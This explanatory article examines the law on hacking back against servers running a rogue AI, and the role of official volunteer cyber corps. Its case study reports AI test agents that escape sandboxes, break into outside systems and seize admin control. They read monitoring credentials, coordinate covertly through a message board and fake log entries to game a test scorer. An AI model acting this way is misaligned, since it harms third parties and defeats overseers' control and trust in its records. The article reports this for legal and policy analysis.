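# Who may attack the servers that run a rogue AI: volunteers, companies and the law of hacking back

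## What a rogue AI runs on, and what the law lets outsiders do about it

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps acting, on one or more computers, against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It need not be malicious. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory to companies from the law firm Alston & Bird, points out that an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions by itself) can go rogue by pursuing a legitimate goal with methods nobody authorised. The advisory's main example is from July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

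A rogue AI has to run on someone's computers. The host is the owner or operator of a computer that runs the AI or part of its operation, whether or not the host knows it. If the developer and the government are slow to act, the victim of an intrusion, a security company or a group of volunteers may want to act instead. No country has a special law for these outsiders, so they fall under ordinary computer-crime law. Whether their actions are legal depends almost entirely on whose computer they act on and who gave them permission.

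### Where the AI runs

A rogue AI may have slipped its restrictions but still be running on its developer's own machines. The developer is then the host and can stop it, provided that someone notices and the AI has not tampered with the controls. The AI may instead run on servers rented from a cloud company, perhaps in the name of an accomplice or of someone whose identity it has stolen. The cloud company is then the host and can close the account. If the AI runs on hijacked machines, there is no account to close, and the host is whoever owns the machine, such as a university or a dental practice, which probably doesn't know the AI is there.

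These arrangements can be combined, because the parts of an AI agent can run on different machines. The model, a very large file of numbers produced by training, runs on a server with specialised chips and a lot of memory, and it outputs text. A much smaller program reads the text, carries out any commands in it and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. That program can run on a cheap server in another country, and its connections can pass through still more machines on the way to a victim. These can include home routers, which are far too weak to run a leading model but can relay its traffic.

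Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, points out in his debate on hacking back with Baker and Volokh that internet traffic shows its most recent hop, not its origin. An attack from computer A that passes through B and C therefore looks to the victim like an attack from C. If a rogue AI is running on A, knocking out C does little more than remove a relay, because the model keeps running and can come back by another route. Shutting down A does much more, but even that fails if a second copy is running elsewhere.

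### A ladder of responses

An outsider's options run from mild to drastic:

| Response | Whose computer it acts on | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the AI's traffic at one's own network | One's own | None |
| Report the AI to the host | Nobody's | None |
| The host switches off its own customer | The host's own | None, beyond its contract with the customer |
| Get a court order against a server, domain or account | Someone else's | The court's |
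| Flood a server with traffic | Someone else's | The owner's or the law's |
| Break in to disable or delete | Someone else's | The owner's or the law's |

Measures up to and including a shutdown by the host need no permission, because everyone involved is either acting on machines they control or only sending a message. Anything beyond that involves an outsider reaching into somebody else's computer, which requires legal permission, for example through a court order.

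*Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a company may generally do as it likes inside its own network and takes on legal risk once it reaches outside. Besides blocking intruders, it can set up decoys, record everything an intruder sends, and divert traffic from malicious domains to its own server. A digital tripwire in a file is lawful while the file stays on the company's network, but it may break the law if it keeps reporting from a thief's computer.

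Reporting to the host carries little risk and can be the quickest solution, because the host can shut down the server without anyone's permission. If the host can't be reached, ignores the report, or is working with whoever started the AI, the outsider is left with going to court or the two responses at the top of the ladder.

Flooding, or a denial-of-service attack, means sending a server so much junk traffic that it cannot answer real requests. The law does not treat this as mild, even though nobody breaks into the server. Flooding is also hard to confine to its target. Raghavan and colleagues warn that an operation against one virtual machine in a cloud can affect the underlying hardware, which other customers share.

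### The default rules

The main U.S. statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Under paragraph (a)(2), anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer commits a crime. The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce, so it covers nearly everything on the internet.

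The damage offence, (a)(5), has three versions. Subparagraph (A) applies to anyone who knowingly sends "a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization". It does not require a break-in, so it can cover flooding a server with traffic. Subparagraphs (B) and (C) do require one. (B) applies if the intruder recklessly causes damage, and (C) applies if the intruder causes both damage and loss, whether or not they were reckless. Damage includes anything that corrupts data or software, or stops people from using a program or computer.

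A first offence under (A) carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of the harms listed in the statute, and normally up to one year if it does not. The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. Volunteers who wiped a rogue AI from ten hijacked machines in that time would probably cross the second threshold, however little each owner lost. Owners can also sue in many cases, and the "loss" they can claim includes the cost of finding out what happened. A host that discovers a stranger has been inside its server will want an investigation, even if the stranger deleted only the AI.

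Governments rely on the exception in subsection (f) of section 1030, which exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a federal, state or local law-enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. It does not mention victims, companies or volunteers, and "lawfully authorized" implies that even an agency needs authority from another source. John Carlin, a former Justice Department lawyer, writes in an essay for Aspen Digital that the exception could arguably let federal agencies deputise private security firms. The government would still make that decision.

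British law reaches much the same result with clearer definitions. Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. Erasing a program counts as access. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3 punishes "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer" by someone who knows that it is unauthorised and intends to impair the computer's operation, or is reckless about impairing it. The maximum is ten years, and temporary impairment is enough, so flooding a server with traffic for an hour still counts. Section 3A covers people who supply tools for these offences, so anyone who hands out attack software to volunteers could be liable. Section 10 allows for conduct that other legislation authorises.

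The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires countries that join it to have offences of the same kind. Article 2 covers intentional access to a computer system "without right", article 4 covers damaging or deleting data, and article 5 covers seriously hindering a system's functioning. These countries' laws therefore differ more in their details and defences than in the basic prohibition.

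All of these laws protect the person entitled to control the computer. An AI has no legal rights, but breaking into its server is still a crime against the host. Under the British Act, doing something to a computer is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether it is done, or has consent from someone who is. Permission from the AI's developer is not enough unless the developer is also the host, so a developer pursuing its own escaped model onto a rented server is legally an outsider too.

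The American statute requires knowledge or intent, and the law firm Alston & Bird finds no case so far on criminal liability for hacking that an AI agent did by itself. The firm expects criminal intent to be hard to prove where neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated what the agent did. So a rogue AI's break-in may not be a crime by anyone, even though a person who knowingly breaks into a computer to pursue the AI commits a fairly clear one.

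### What counts as a defensive measure

Congress has given private defenders one express authorisation, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (text at the Cyber Policy Portal). Notwithstanding any other law, the Act lets a private entity operate a "defensive measure" on its own system, and on another organisation's system with that organisation's written consent. The definition of the term in title 6 of the U.S. Code (2020) starts broadly, covering anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. It fits a rogue AI well enough, since it defines a threat by what an action may do to a system, regardless of whether a human is behind it.

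The Act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner has not consented. This rules out breaking into a server or flooding it with enough traffic to disable it. The Act does help when the owner consents. For example, a university that finds a rogue AI on its cluster can authorize a security company in writing to go in and remove it. This may be the most useful provision in American law for dealing with hijacked machines, but someone has to find their owners first.

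The Act was in force on 5 December 2026, with six days to run. Congress passed it with a ten-year limit, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) traces the short renewals that followed and a second lapse of several days after 30 January 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a further stopgap keeps the Act in force until 11 December, and that banks and utilities are among those asking for an extension to 2035. Another lapse would remove the legal protection for companies that share information about threats, making it somewhat riskier to warn others, but it would not make it a crime to defend one's own network.

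### Does a victim already have a right of self-help?

Carlin describes the prevailing view as a blanket prohibition on hacking back by private parties. Stewart Baker, a former official of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, thinks this misreads the statute. Section 1030 forbids access "without authorization" but does not define the term. Baker argues that ownership of a machine does not alone determine who is authorized to access it, because trespass law gives some people a right to enter land they don't own. In his view, a victim pursuing stolen data has a similar claim, and courts ordinarily interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. He adds that the Budapest Convention's phrase "without right" makes it natural for a defendant to claim a right.

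Kerr replies that Baker has trespass law wrong, because people may not break into a house to recover their own property, and a rescuer who enters without permission still trespasses and must plead a defence. Kerr's argument seems stronger. Baker's reading is also harder to defend after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, which Carlin takes to mean that the purpose of the access is irrelevant. Baker's argument would hardly apply in Britain, because Parliament defined "unauthorised" by reference to the person responsible for the computer.

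Even if Baker is right, the argument is of little use against a rogue AI. Baker wants victims to be able to gather information from an attacker's machines, but calls trashing those machines "dumb". When the machine belongs to a third party whom the attacker has also hacked, Baker asks what further harm the owner suffers if a victim looks around as well. That is a fair question about looking, but shutting the machine down would obviously harm the owner further. A volunteer who has lost no data also has no stolen property to pursue.

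The remaining possibility is a general defence, such as defence of property. Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, points out that federal assault law does not mention self-defence either, yet courts allow it, and he argues that they should allow defence of property in the same way. Kerr doubts it. He reads *Dixon v. United States* (2006) as making the defence depend on what Congress would have wanted for the particular offence, and when Congress wrote section 1030 it included an exception for agencies but none for victims. Kerr also found only about 30 federal criminal cases that discussed defence of property, nearly all of them about physical assault. Volokh thinks the defence is rare because federal prosecutors seldom charge people who push a thief away. Both acknowledged that no court had decided the point.

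The defence would fit badly anyway, because the treatise that Volokh quotes justifies conduct "harmful to the aggressor", and an attack on a hijacked machine harms its owner. Volokh acknowledges this problem and asks what happens if the computer belongs to a hospital or an emergency call centre, where switching it off might amount to lethal force.

Necessity, the defence of breaking the law to prevent a greater harm, looks more promising when the AI is doing something really dangerous. Kerr concedes that if any existing doctrine fits Baker's case, it is this one. But Baker doubts that federal law recognises it, and Volokh is not sure either. Courts that accept necessity generally ask why the defendant had no lawful alternative. Someone who flooded a server would have to explain why they could not reach the host or get an emergency court order, which would be very hard if the host was a cloud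 company that can be reached by phone.

Private parties should therefore assume they need permission before they do anything to the machine. Carlin advises them to work with law enforcement or go to court, and to hold off on anything more aggressive until Congress changes the rule. Some members of Congress have been trying to change it since 2017.

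## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is probably the best-documented case of AI agents acting on strangers' computers against their developer's wishes. The models ran at OpenAI, but the agents worked through machines belonging to several other parties. Each party could lawfully switch off only its own machines.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write working attacks on known software flaws. It had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had put the models in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the breach to cheating by agents stuck on the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. Some of those 198 tasks may be impossible. The agents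 reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. There they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, did the rest.

The attack depended on five kinds of machine:

| Machine | What the agents used it for | Who could lawfully switch it off |
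|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research cluster | Running the models | OpenAI |
| A container rented from the cloud firm Modal | Launching the attack | Modal or its customer |
| A user account at an unnamed service | Storing attack files and credentials | The service or the account holder |
| Public paste and relay services | Passing on requests and results | The operator of each service |
| Hugging Face's servers | The target, and a channel for commands | Hugging Face |

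### OpenAI's research cluster

Only OpenAI could stop the models themselves, and it needed no permission because the machines were its own. It had several chances to stop them before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to, but OpenAI let the work continue (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

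On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, whose agents were using an internal server for software packages to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the package server down. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so on 5 July they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

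OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the message board at the time. It also says the monitoring it has since added, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI therefore had the authority and the means to prevent the break-in, but nobody with the power to stop the run understood how serious the warnings were. For future incidents, it plans to settle who may pause or terminate a run, which suggests this was unclear even inside the company.

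The attack had largely died down before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Three outside reviewers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the reviewers identified. The reviewers do not know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face dates its detection and response to the week that began on 13 July, so it probably did not stop them. The attack may have faded because the runs expired rather than because a person decided to end it.

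OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but a company whose AI holds such credentials can't be sure that its controls will keep working.

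In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked the test from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models and had locked away the files that contain them. It then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert, even though it owned the machines and had full access to them.

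### The machines in between

Modal rents out computing power. Its customers run programs in containers, which are isolated compartments on Modal's servers. On 9 July the agents began running commands in a container that held an application from CyberGym, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as the project behind ExploitGym. So the agents had taken over a machine connected with their own test, though its owner had no part in OpenAI's run. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way".

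The customer could have closed the entry point, and Modal could presumably have suspended the container under its contract. OpenAI does not say whether either did so, or when. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", according to the company's summary of its technical timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary gives no legal basis for this. If the customer consented in writing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably covers it. If Hugging Face went in without anyone's consent, it was reading files on a stranger's machine, and the open entry point would be a rather weak excuse.

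The next machine belonged to a service that stores software files, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Someone had earlier leaked the credentials for one user's account there, and from 9 to 13 July the agents used the account to store attack files and more credentials. After its alert of 19 July, OpenAI started what it calls "a controlled process" to preserve the public files and remove them. OpenAI owned neither the account nor the service. The service could allow the removal, but OpenAI does not say who did. If OpenAI had instead logged in with the leaked credentials, it would have had a better motive than its agents but would have done roughly the same thing.

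The agents also passed requests and results through paste sites, temporary tunnels, a tool for testing web requests and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Each operator could have blocked the agents, but only after distinguishing them from its ordinary users. Blocking them at one service would have achieved little while the others stayed open. The Decoder reports that the agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

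### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face mostly defended itself on its own machines, where it needed no permission. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company closed the flaw that had let the attacker in, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The agents had also used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site as part of their command-and-control system, the computers or online services through which an attacker sends instructions to machines it has taken over. To cut that channel, the company only had to remove the dataset.

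*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The Decoder says that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), on its own hardware. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days and didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

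Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safety filters, but it advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident. That is reasonable advice for a company with its own specialised chips, but volunteers might well have none, and would then be trying to identify a fast-moving attacker by hand.

Attribution, or working out who or what is behind an attack and where it comes from, finally succeeded when the two companies talked to each other. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models had caused it. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, because it had found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and wanted them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the attack. According to *Now we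 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Together, the companies had enough evidence to identify the source, and they might have done so on 17 July if they had compared it then.

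### What the outside reviewers found

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of these quickly joined in. The reviewers attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

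OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe an attempt to steal the answers, but the reviewers think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Many had already worked out how to produce a passing answer, but believed the scorer would disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. Some therefore looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries. The reviewers saw only obvious tests of this technique and can't rule out subtler ones, so logs may be an unreliable way to follow a rogue AI.

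Shutting down one agent would have done little to stop the attack, because hundreds of them were sharing discoveries. The board was a much better target, because it ran on a single package server and most of the agents' coordination went through it. But the server was inside OpenAI, so only OpenAI could lawfully turn it off. The agents had also replaced an earlier board within three days of OpenAI taking it offline on 5 July.

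OpenAI could redact non-public information from the review, though the reviewers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had more material than they could read, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Most importantly here, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident from the review, so the account of the 27 June decision, and of who switched off what afterwards, comes from OpenAI alone.

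### If someone had struck back

Suppose that on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of volunteers had decided to knock out the source of the attack. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight one running without restrictions. The source Hugging Face could see was the container at Modal. Flooding or wiping that container would have hit a bystander, while the research models kept running at OpenAI for several more days. It would also have come too late, because the last action Hugging Face reconstructed took place on 13 July.

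An earlier strike would have been more useful. Late on 12 July the agents connected the container to Hugging Face's internal network, and within about two hours they had downloaded the company's source code. Disabling the container in between might have prevented the theft, or at least delayed it. But Hugging Face could have done the same by cutting the container off from its own network, which would have broken no law and harmed nobody. The agents also had another way out, through OpenAI's package server, and had already used both routes that day to download the same private 731-megabyte file.

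Wiping the container would also have destroyed evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions using logs it had retrieved from the container. Without those logs, the company would have known much less about what the agents had taken and might have needed longer to recognise OpenAI's part in the attack.

The volunteers would have been in more legal trouble than OpenAI. Under the American statute, intentionally damaging the container without permission is a crime whatever the reason, and the container's owner might also have sued. Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges, and compares the breach with the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which spread out of control across the early internet. The damage is comparable, but the student meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandboxes. OpenAI's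 lack of intent would probably protect it, but intent would count against the volunteers, who would have damaged the container on purpose.

Schneier also imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model, and thinks it would have caused an international crisis. On 16 July Hugging Face could not rule out that such a model was responsible. Volunteers who guessed that a foreign company was behind the attack and attacked its servers could have started such a crisis over an American company's test.

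Striking back may not always be pointless. Nobody outside OpenAI had to stop the models in this case, because the company began shutting the runs down itself after its own alert of 19 July. An accomplice running a rogue AI on its servers might not shut it down. But the victim of the July attack could not have known on the day which kind of host it was facing, because the container would have looked much the same from outside in either case.

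### Other agents that reached outside systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing transcripts of its own cyber tests on 23 July. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. In about 141,000 runs, it found three incidents, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest was from April. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, the models got into the systems of three companies, and neither Anthropic nor the companies noticed at the time.

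The review missed a fourth case, which Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* dates to January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached the open internet during a test that was supposed to be a simulation. It collected credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek reports that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. A right to hack back would not have helped any of these victims, because they didn't know they had an intruder.

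OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with updates from July to September, still ranks the Hugging Face breach as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. By September the breach had prompted a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes how another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

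This time an alert went off only about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule requiring staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false.

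## Estonia's Cyber Defence League and other official volunteer corps

Unlike Hugging Face, which had a security team that could rebuild its own servers, a school or dental practice with a rogue AI on its machines probably has nobody who could do this. A government can prepare for such cases by recruiting civilian experts, checking their backgrounds, and deciding who may call them out. The best-known corps of this kind is the Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League, often called the Estonian Cyber Defence League.

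### How the Estonian unit began

In spring 2007, cyberattacks hit Estonia during the street protests known as the Bronze Nights. Most observers gave much of the credit for the response to experts in companies and government who were already working together, according to *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013), a legal study for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Estonian banks had cooperated on secure online banking since 1996, and the country had set up a national incident response team in 2006.

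That September, Ülo Jaaksoo, the head of a software company, proposed a "Cyber Defence League" modelled on the Estonian Defence League, an armed volunteer organisation founded in 1918. The first cyber groups formed inside the Defence League in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009, and the government formally established the unit in January 2011.

### Command, vetting and training

The unit's legal basis is *The Estonian Defence League Act*, which Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed in 2013. The Act places the League under the Ministry of Defence and allows only a law to widen or restrict the League's rights, so neither a minister nor the unit's commander can give the volunteers new powers. Since July 2024, the Act has listed the cyber unit as one of the League's 16 districts. The other 15 each cover a part of the country.

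According to Kaska and colleagues, the head of the cyber unit is a professional officer who reports to the commander of the League, who is subordinate to the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces. In peacetime the Defence Forces direct only the League's military training, but in wartime they take command of the whole organisation.

Members must be Estonian citizens aged at least 18. The Act bars people with certain criminal records and anyone who knowingly gave false information when applying. According to Kaska and colleagues, applicants to the cyber unit also needed two existing members to vouch for them, agreed to a background check and took an oath. Lawyers and teachers could join, as well as technical specialists.

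According to Põllumäe (2024), in *Vabariigi Valitsuse määruse Vabariigi Valitsuse 10. oktoobri 2013. a määruse nr 151*, a Ministry of Defence memorandum on draft changes to the League's rules, League headquarters first checks the applicant's personal data. The local board may then call the applicant to an interview, and the head of the unit decides within 60 days of receiving a complete application. This is fast enough for a standing corps but far too slow for recruiting people during a week-long incident.

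The Estonian Defence League's *General info* page gives a membership of about 18,000, up from nearly 14,000 in 2013. These figures are little guide to the size of the cyber unit, which the League did not publish at the time of the 2013 study. The unit wanted a core of skilled professionals rather than a mass membership.

Members of Estonia's Cyber Defence League train through seminars and exercises, including Locked Shields, the NATO centre's annual cyber defence exercise. They work without pay, though the League may reimburse their costs, and they can take up to ten days of unpaid leave from their jobs for League activities. A member with compelling reasons can decline a task without punishment. Once on duty, members must follow lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and an order does not excuse them for breaking the law.

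### What the unit may do, and to whose computers

Most of the unit's routine work is training and prevention, which doesn't involve chasing active intruders. In February 2011 it helped introduce malware screening on school computers in Tartu, and it has also helped install and test Estonia's electronic voting system. It held eight cyber defence seminars for government institutions in 2011 and 2012.

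When an incident occurs, the Act allows an outside body to invite the League to help with cyber security "under the direction of a competent authority". A government regulation sets the procedure. Under an April 2013 draft described by Kaska and colleagues, the request would normally come from the Information System Authority, the state agency responsible for cyber security, or from a body responsible for internal security. The requesting body would have to show that it couldn't do the job in time and had no other means. The League's commander would then decide, weighing the urgency of the threat against the cost and the availability of suitable members. A private company could not call out the volunteers itself but could ask the Authority to do so.

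The draft allowed "active" measures, which meant things like security testing and reducing threats, not hacking back. The unit monitors its own members to make sure they do not engage in offensive cyber activities. Kaska and colleagues cite no specific statutory ban on such activities. The limit comes from the unit's defined tasks and the ordinary criminal law against unauthorised access.

So membership by itself gives nobody authority over a computer whose owner has not asked for help. An invitation might. Under an amendment in force since July 2024, when a public body invites the League to help with one of these tasks, the League has that body's powers to the extent of the task. The Information System Authority has a fairly strong power of its own under Riigikogu's *Cybersecurity Act* (2018). It may restrict the use of a system, or access to it, if all of these conditions hold:

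- a cyber incident there is compromising or harming the security of another system;
- the administrator cannot deal with the threat, or cannot do so in time;
- no less intrusive measure would work;
- the intervention does not cause anyone disproportionate damage.

The two Acts together suggest that the Authority could invite volunteers to cut off a stranger's server in an emergency. Neither Act provides for this explicitly, and an Estonian court might read the invitation more narrowly. But this is probably the closest Estonian law comes to letting volunteers act against a rogue AI without the host's consent.

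The Cybersecurity Act expressly lets the Authority enter a system only under its rules on administrative supervision, which in Estonian law generally means oversight of public bodies. The corresponding provision for private owners mentions restricting a system but not entering it, so disconnecting a company's server from the internet would fit the wording much better than logging in to delete a model. The Authority must also record what it does and tell the owner at the first opportunity.

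The second condition could be a problem if the host is an accomplice, because the Act requires the administrator to be unable to stop the rogue AI, and an accomplice is unwilling to. The Authority can order companies that the Act regulates, such as large cloud providers, to stop breaching the Act's security requirements, with a penalty of up to €70,000 each time they fail to comply. Such an order might work well on a reputable cloud company whose customer is the accomplice, but it would be less effective against an accomplice with a few servers in a garage.

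### State corps in the United States

American states have set up smaller corps for similar reasons. Their laws generally make a request from the victim the starting point.

Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps Act of 2017 lets the state's technology department send volunteers to a local government, school, non-profit or business that asks for help with a cyber incident. Before the Act, the corps could deploy only after the governor had declared an emergency, so it was of little use in ordinary incidents. Volunteers are unpaid, though the department may cover their travel and subsistence. They sign a contract that includes a duty of confidentiality, and undergo a criminal background check. The Act protects the state from being sued over volunteers' mistakes. It also protects volunteers who act within their authority, unless they are grossly negligent or seriously breach the contract.

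Texas passed a similar law in 2021, but with a higher threshold for deployment. Its volunteers can deploy only when an incident affects several public bodies or the governor declares a disaster caused by such an incident, and an affected body must request them in either case. Texas also gives them wider protection from lawsuits, since a volunteer acting in good faith is liable only for wilful and wanton misconduct. A private company that found a rogue AI on its servers could request help from Michigan's corps, but not from volunteers under the Texas law. In 2025 Texas created a Cyber Command to take over much of the state's cyber security work.

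Ohio's Cyber Reserve, created by a 2019 law, is closer to the Estonian model because it is under the adjutant general, who also runs the state's National Guard. Members train without pay but are paid when the governor orders them to active duty, which makes it easier to count on them for more than a few days. The governor can send them to protect public bodies and critical infrastructure, or to a business or citizen who asks.

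None of these laws authorises volunteers to break into an attacker's server. Immunity from lawsuits wouldn't authorise it either, because that immunity covers damage done during authorised work and does not make unauthorised access lawful under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Finding and removing a rogue AI with the host's consent

A corps would be most useful to hosts that want to remove a rogue AI but don't know how. Suppose a university learns that one of its servers is attacking other organisations. With the university's permission, volunteers could cut the server off from the internet and copy its logs and memory before anyone switches it off. They could then look for the model's files, the smaller program that carries out the model's commands, and any passwords the AI has stolen. The university would need to cancel those passwords and rebuild the affected machines, and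 the volunteers could check other machines for copies of the AI.

If they found only a relay or the smaller program, its connections might point to the next machine. They could then ask that machine's owner for permission again. Following the chain this way is slow, and one owner who doesn't answer can stop it, but every step is legal and the evidence survives.

Contacts between members might matter as much as their technical skills. Kaska and colleagues argue that the unit's training creates informal channels and trust between experts at different organisations, which are essential for cooperation in a major incident. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch for three days before they realised they were investigating the same attack. A corps with trusted members at both companies might have put the evidence together sooner, if their employers had let them share it.

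The volunteers would also need their own computing equipment, because commercial models may refuse to analyse an attack, as they did for Hugging Face. The Riigikogu requires the Defence Forces to supply the League with weapons, uniforms and other military equipment, but does not mention computing equipment. Giving a corps its own chips and an open-weight model would probably help more than giving it a new legal power.

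It's unclear how well the existing unit would perform. *Estonian Defence League's Cyber Defence Unit Enhancing Vital Service Providers' Cyber Security*, a master's thesis (Koppelmann, 2022), looks at a major incident at a vital service provider before the government has declared a national emergency. A rogue AI would also be easiest to contain at that stage. Koppelmann interviewed the providers and the unit, scored what the providers needed and what the unit could offer, and used the differences to recommend changes to the unit's planning documents and preventive work.

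Kaska and colleagues identify a more basic weakness in that the best volunteers often have demanding jobs in the organisations most likely to be attacked. If a rogue AI were spreading through several companies at once, their employers would want them at work. Agreements with employers could help, but employers would probably insist on an exception for this kind of crisis. The study therefore treats the unit as a supplement to the government's own capacity.

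Speed is another limit. Under the Estonian Cybersecurity Act, regulated organisations must report a significant incident within 24 hours of noticing it, and the Authority replies within 24 hours where possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took its source code within about two hours of connecting to its internal network. A corps called out through these channels would have arrived too late to prevent the theft. It could still help against an AI that stays on hijacked machines for weeks.

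### Whether to widen the remit

The case for giving a corps more power is strongest when the host can't be found or doesn't respond. A rogue AI might be running on hundreds of hijacked machines, and a government agency with a small staff could not disconnect them all quickly. Volunteers who have passed a background check and work under an official's direction would be much safer helpers than strangers who volunteer online. Estonia may already have most of the necessary law, but it lacks a clear statement that invited volunteers can use the Authority's power, and a rule for hosts who refuse to act.

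The first objection to using volunteers is that one could disconnect the wrong server and shut down a hospital system. A volunteer may know much less about a server than its owner does. It also isn't clear who would pay for the damage. Kaska and colleagues left open what remedy third parties should have if the unit's activities harmed them, and Michigan's immunity rules could leave innocent owners, some of them victims of the AI themselves, with no one to sue.

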